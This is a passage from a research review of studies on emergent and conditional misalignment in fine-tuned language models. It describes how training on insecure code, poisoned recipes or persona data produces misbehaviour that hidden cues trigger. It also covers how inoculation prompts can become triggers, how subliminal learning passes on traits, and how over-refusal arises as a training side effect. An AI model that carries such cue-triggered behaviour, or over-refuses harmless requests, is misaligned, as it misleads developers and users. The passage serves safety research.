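### Three remedies and the cues that undo them

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways to prevent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour look acceptable. All three worked on ordinary questions. But some misbehaviour returned when the questions contained cues from the training data, an effect the researchers call conditional misalignment.

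| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% good chat data, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Requests for insecure code for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

**Mixing in good data.** Good data can apparently hide the problem in much smaller amounts than it takes to remove it. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% without the cue, which was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string and had no connection with harm.

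The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The other 80% were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

A dataset that mixes helpful answers to harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones has a similar structure. The bad examples are all about topics such as weapons and fraud, so these topics could become the cue. That would be hard to notice, because a developer who asks about fraud and gets a harmful answer would take it for ordinary compliance.

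The evidence against later training on good data as a remedy is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. With the cue, the misbehaviour rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it, but that is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs). Later training removed nearly all of the misbehaviour in this test, though a developer would have to know the right cue to find the rest.

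Inoculation prompting adds a line to each training prompt that presents the bad behaviour as expected, so that the model is less likely to behave badly when the line is absent. Anthropic researchers reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in their reinforcement learning, and the company has started using it to train Claude.

The added instruction can itself become a cue for the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. In most runs, the trained model almost never called itself Hitler without the instruction, compared with 31% of the time after training without inoculation. With the instruction, it did so nearly every time. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters made it call itself Hitler.

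Inoculation was more reliable when the model being trained had written the data itself, and when the reasoning was left in the data. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 was tested with the exact training instruction. It gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of general questions if another model had written the data, and to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under its training instruction was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and 3.1% when they left it in.

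The prompt that generates a refusal could also serve as an inoculation prompt during training. If MoGU's instruction to write a "rejection response" stayed in the training example, it would explain the refusal of a question about basil, and the model might be less inclined to refuse other questions. By the same logic, prompts that happened to resemble the instruction might trigger unexpected refusals. Dubiński and colleagues did not test refusals, so these are extrapolations.

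### Is the generalisation predictable?

Talk of hidden personas and triggers makes emergent misalignment sound mysterious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They tested this by measuring how far 822 questions were from the training requests inside the model before training. Their distance is

d = 1 − cos(a, c)

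where a is the model's activation for the question and c the average activation for the training requests. After training on bad code or bad advice, the models gave worse answers to questions that had been closer to the data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73.

The true relationship for single questions is probably weaker. Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best correlation, both of which raise the figure. Their automated judge's scores also correlated at only about 0.6 with human scores. For the three datasets of bad advice, the closer questions tended to be more open-ended and so left more room for a bad answer. The insecure-code data showed no such pattern, so open-endedness can't explain the result for that dataset.

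The format of the data also had a large effect. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the meaning, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. This fits the results on cues. We should expect more misbehaviour on questions in the same format as the training data, because they resemble it more closely.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning a model with putting eight harmful demonstrations in its prompt. Across four models, the correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.745 after fine-tuning on insecure code and +0.429 with the demonstrations. Both methods produced bad answers, but to different questions. Testing how a strong model behaves with harmful demonstrations in its prompt is therefore a poor way to predict how another model will behave after training on the output.

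This suggests where to look for the misbehaviour, which is still real. A developer who trains a model on harmful answers should test it on harmless requests that share the topics and format of the training data, as well as on a standard set of questions.

### Imitating a response or ranking it lower

How much of this applies to a project depends on how training uses the undesired response. Supervised fine-tuning on a harmful answer teaches the model to produce it, while DPO teaches the model to avoid it if it is the worse response in a pair. If the pair's labels are swapped, DPO also teaches the model to favour the undesired response.

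| Use of the undesired response | Direct effect on the trained model | Evidence in this section |
|---|---|---|
| Target in supervised fine-tuning | More likely to produce it | Poisoned refusals, emergent and conditional misalignment |
| Worse response in DPO | Less likely to produce it, relative to the better response | Yuan and colleagues' comparison below |
| Context before a refusal, as in DeRTa | Learns to stop and refuse | Fewer successful attacks, more over-refusal |
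| Example for a reward model or classifier | None, since a separate model learns from it | None |

The emergent misalignment experiments by Dubiński and colleagues and by Li and colleagues all used supervised fine-tuning and apply most directly to MoGU's answering copy. The router relies on that copy for harmless requests, so any broad misbehaviour would appear in everyday use, though five tokens leave little room for bad advice.

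The findings on triggers and opening apologies also come mainly from imitation, but the imitated responses are refusals of harmful requests, which developers want. These findings matter to nearly every developer who trains a model to refuse, including those who never generate undesired responses.

For ranking, the closest evidence is a comparison by Yuan and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 70B with DPO on the same safety data they had used for DeRTa, with the harmful answers as the rejected responses. The average success rate of the six attacks fell from 70.6% to about 61%, so using harmful answers this way made the model somewhat safer. The researchers did not test for broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions. Such misbehaviour seems unlikely because DPO trains the model away from the harmful answers, but ranking could have other side effects, such as the over-refusal in OpenAI's failed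 run.

### Traits that pass through generated data

Even when the responses are the desired ones, a model trained on another model's output can acquire some of that model's behavioural traits, including unwanted ones, through signals hidden in the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. A filter that checks the text for harmful content or refusals would not detect these signals.

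A temporary trait, such as an inclination to refuse caused by three example refusals in a few-shot prompt, might pass on in this way. If the strong model's other responses carried traces of that inclination, a dataset of good answers from the same prompt could make another model more likely to refuse. Dubiński and colleagues cite subliminal learning, but their experiments do not test whether a trait set only by a prompt can pass to another model through unrelated data.

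A developer could test this directly for refusals by having the strong model answer the same harmless requests twice, once with example refusals in its prompt and once without. The developer would then remove every refusal from both sets of answers, train one copy of the same model on each set, and compare how often the two copies over-refuse.
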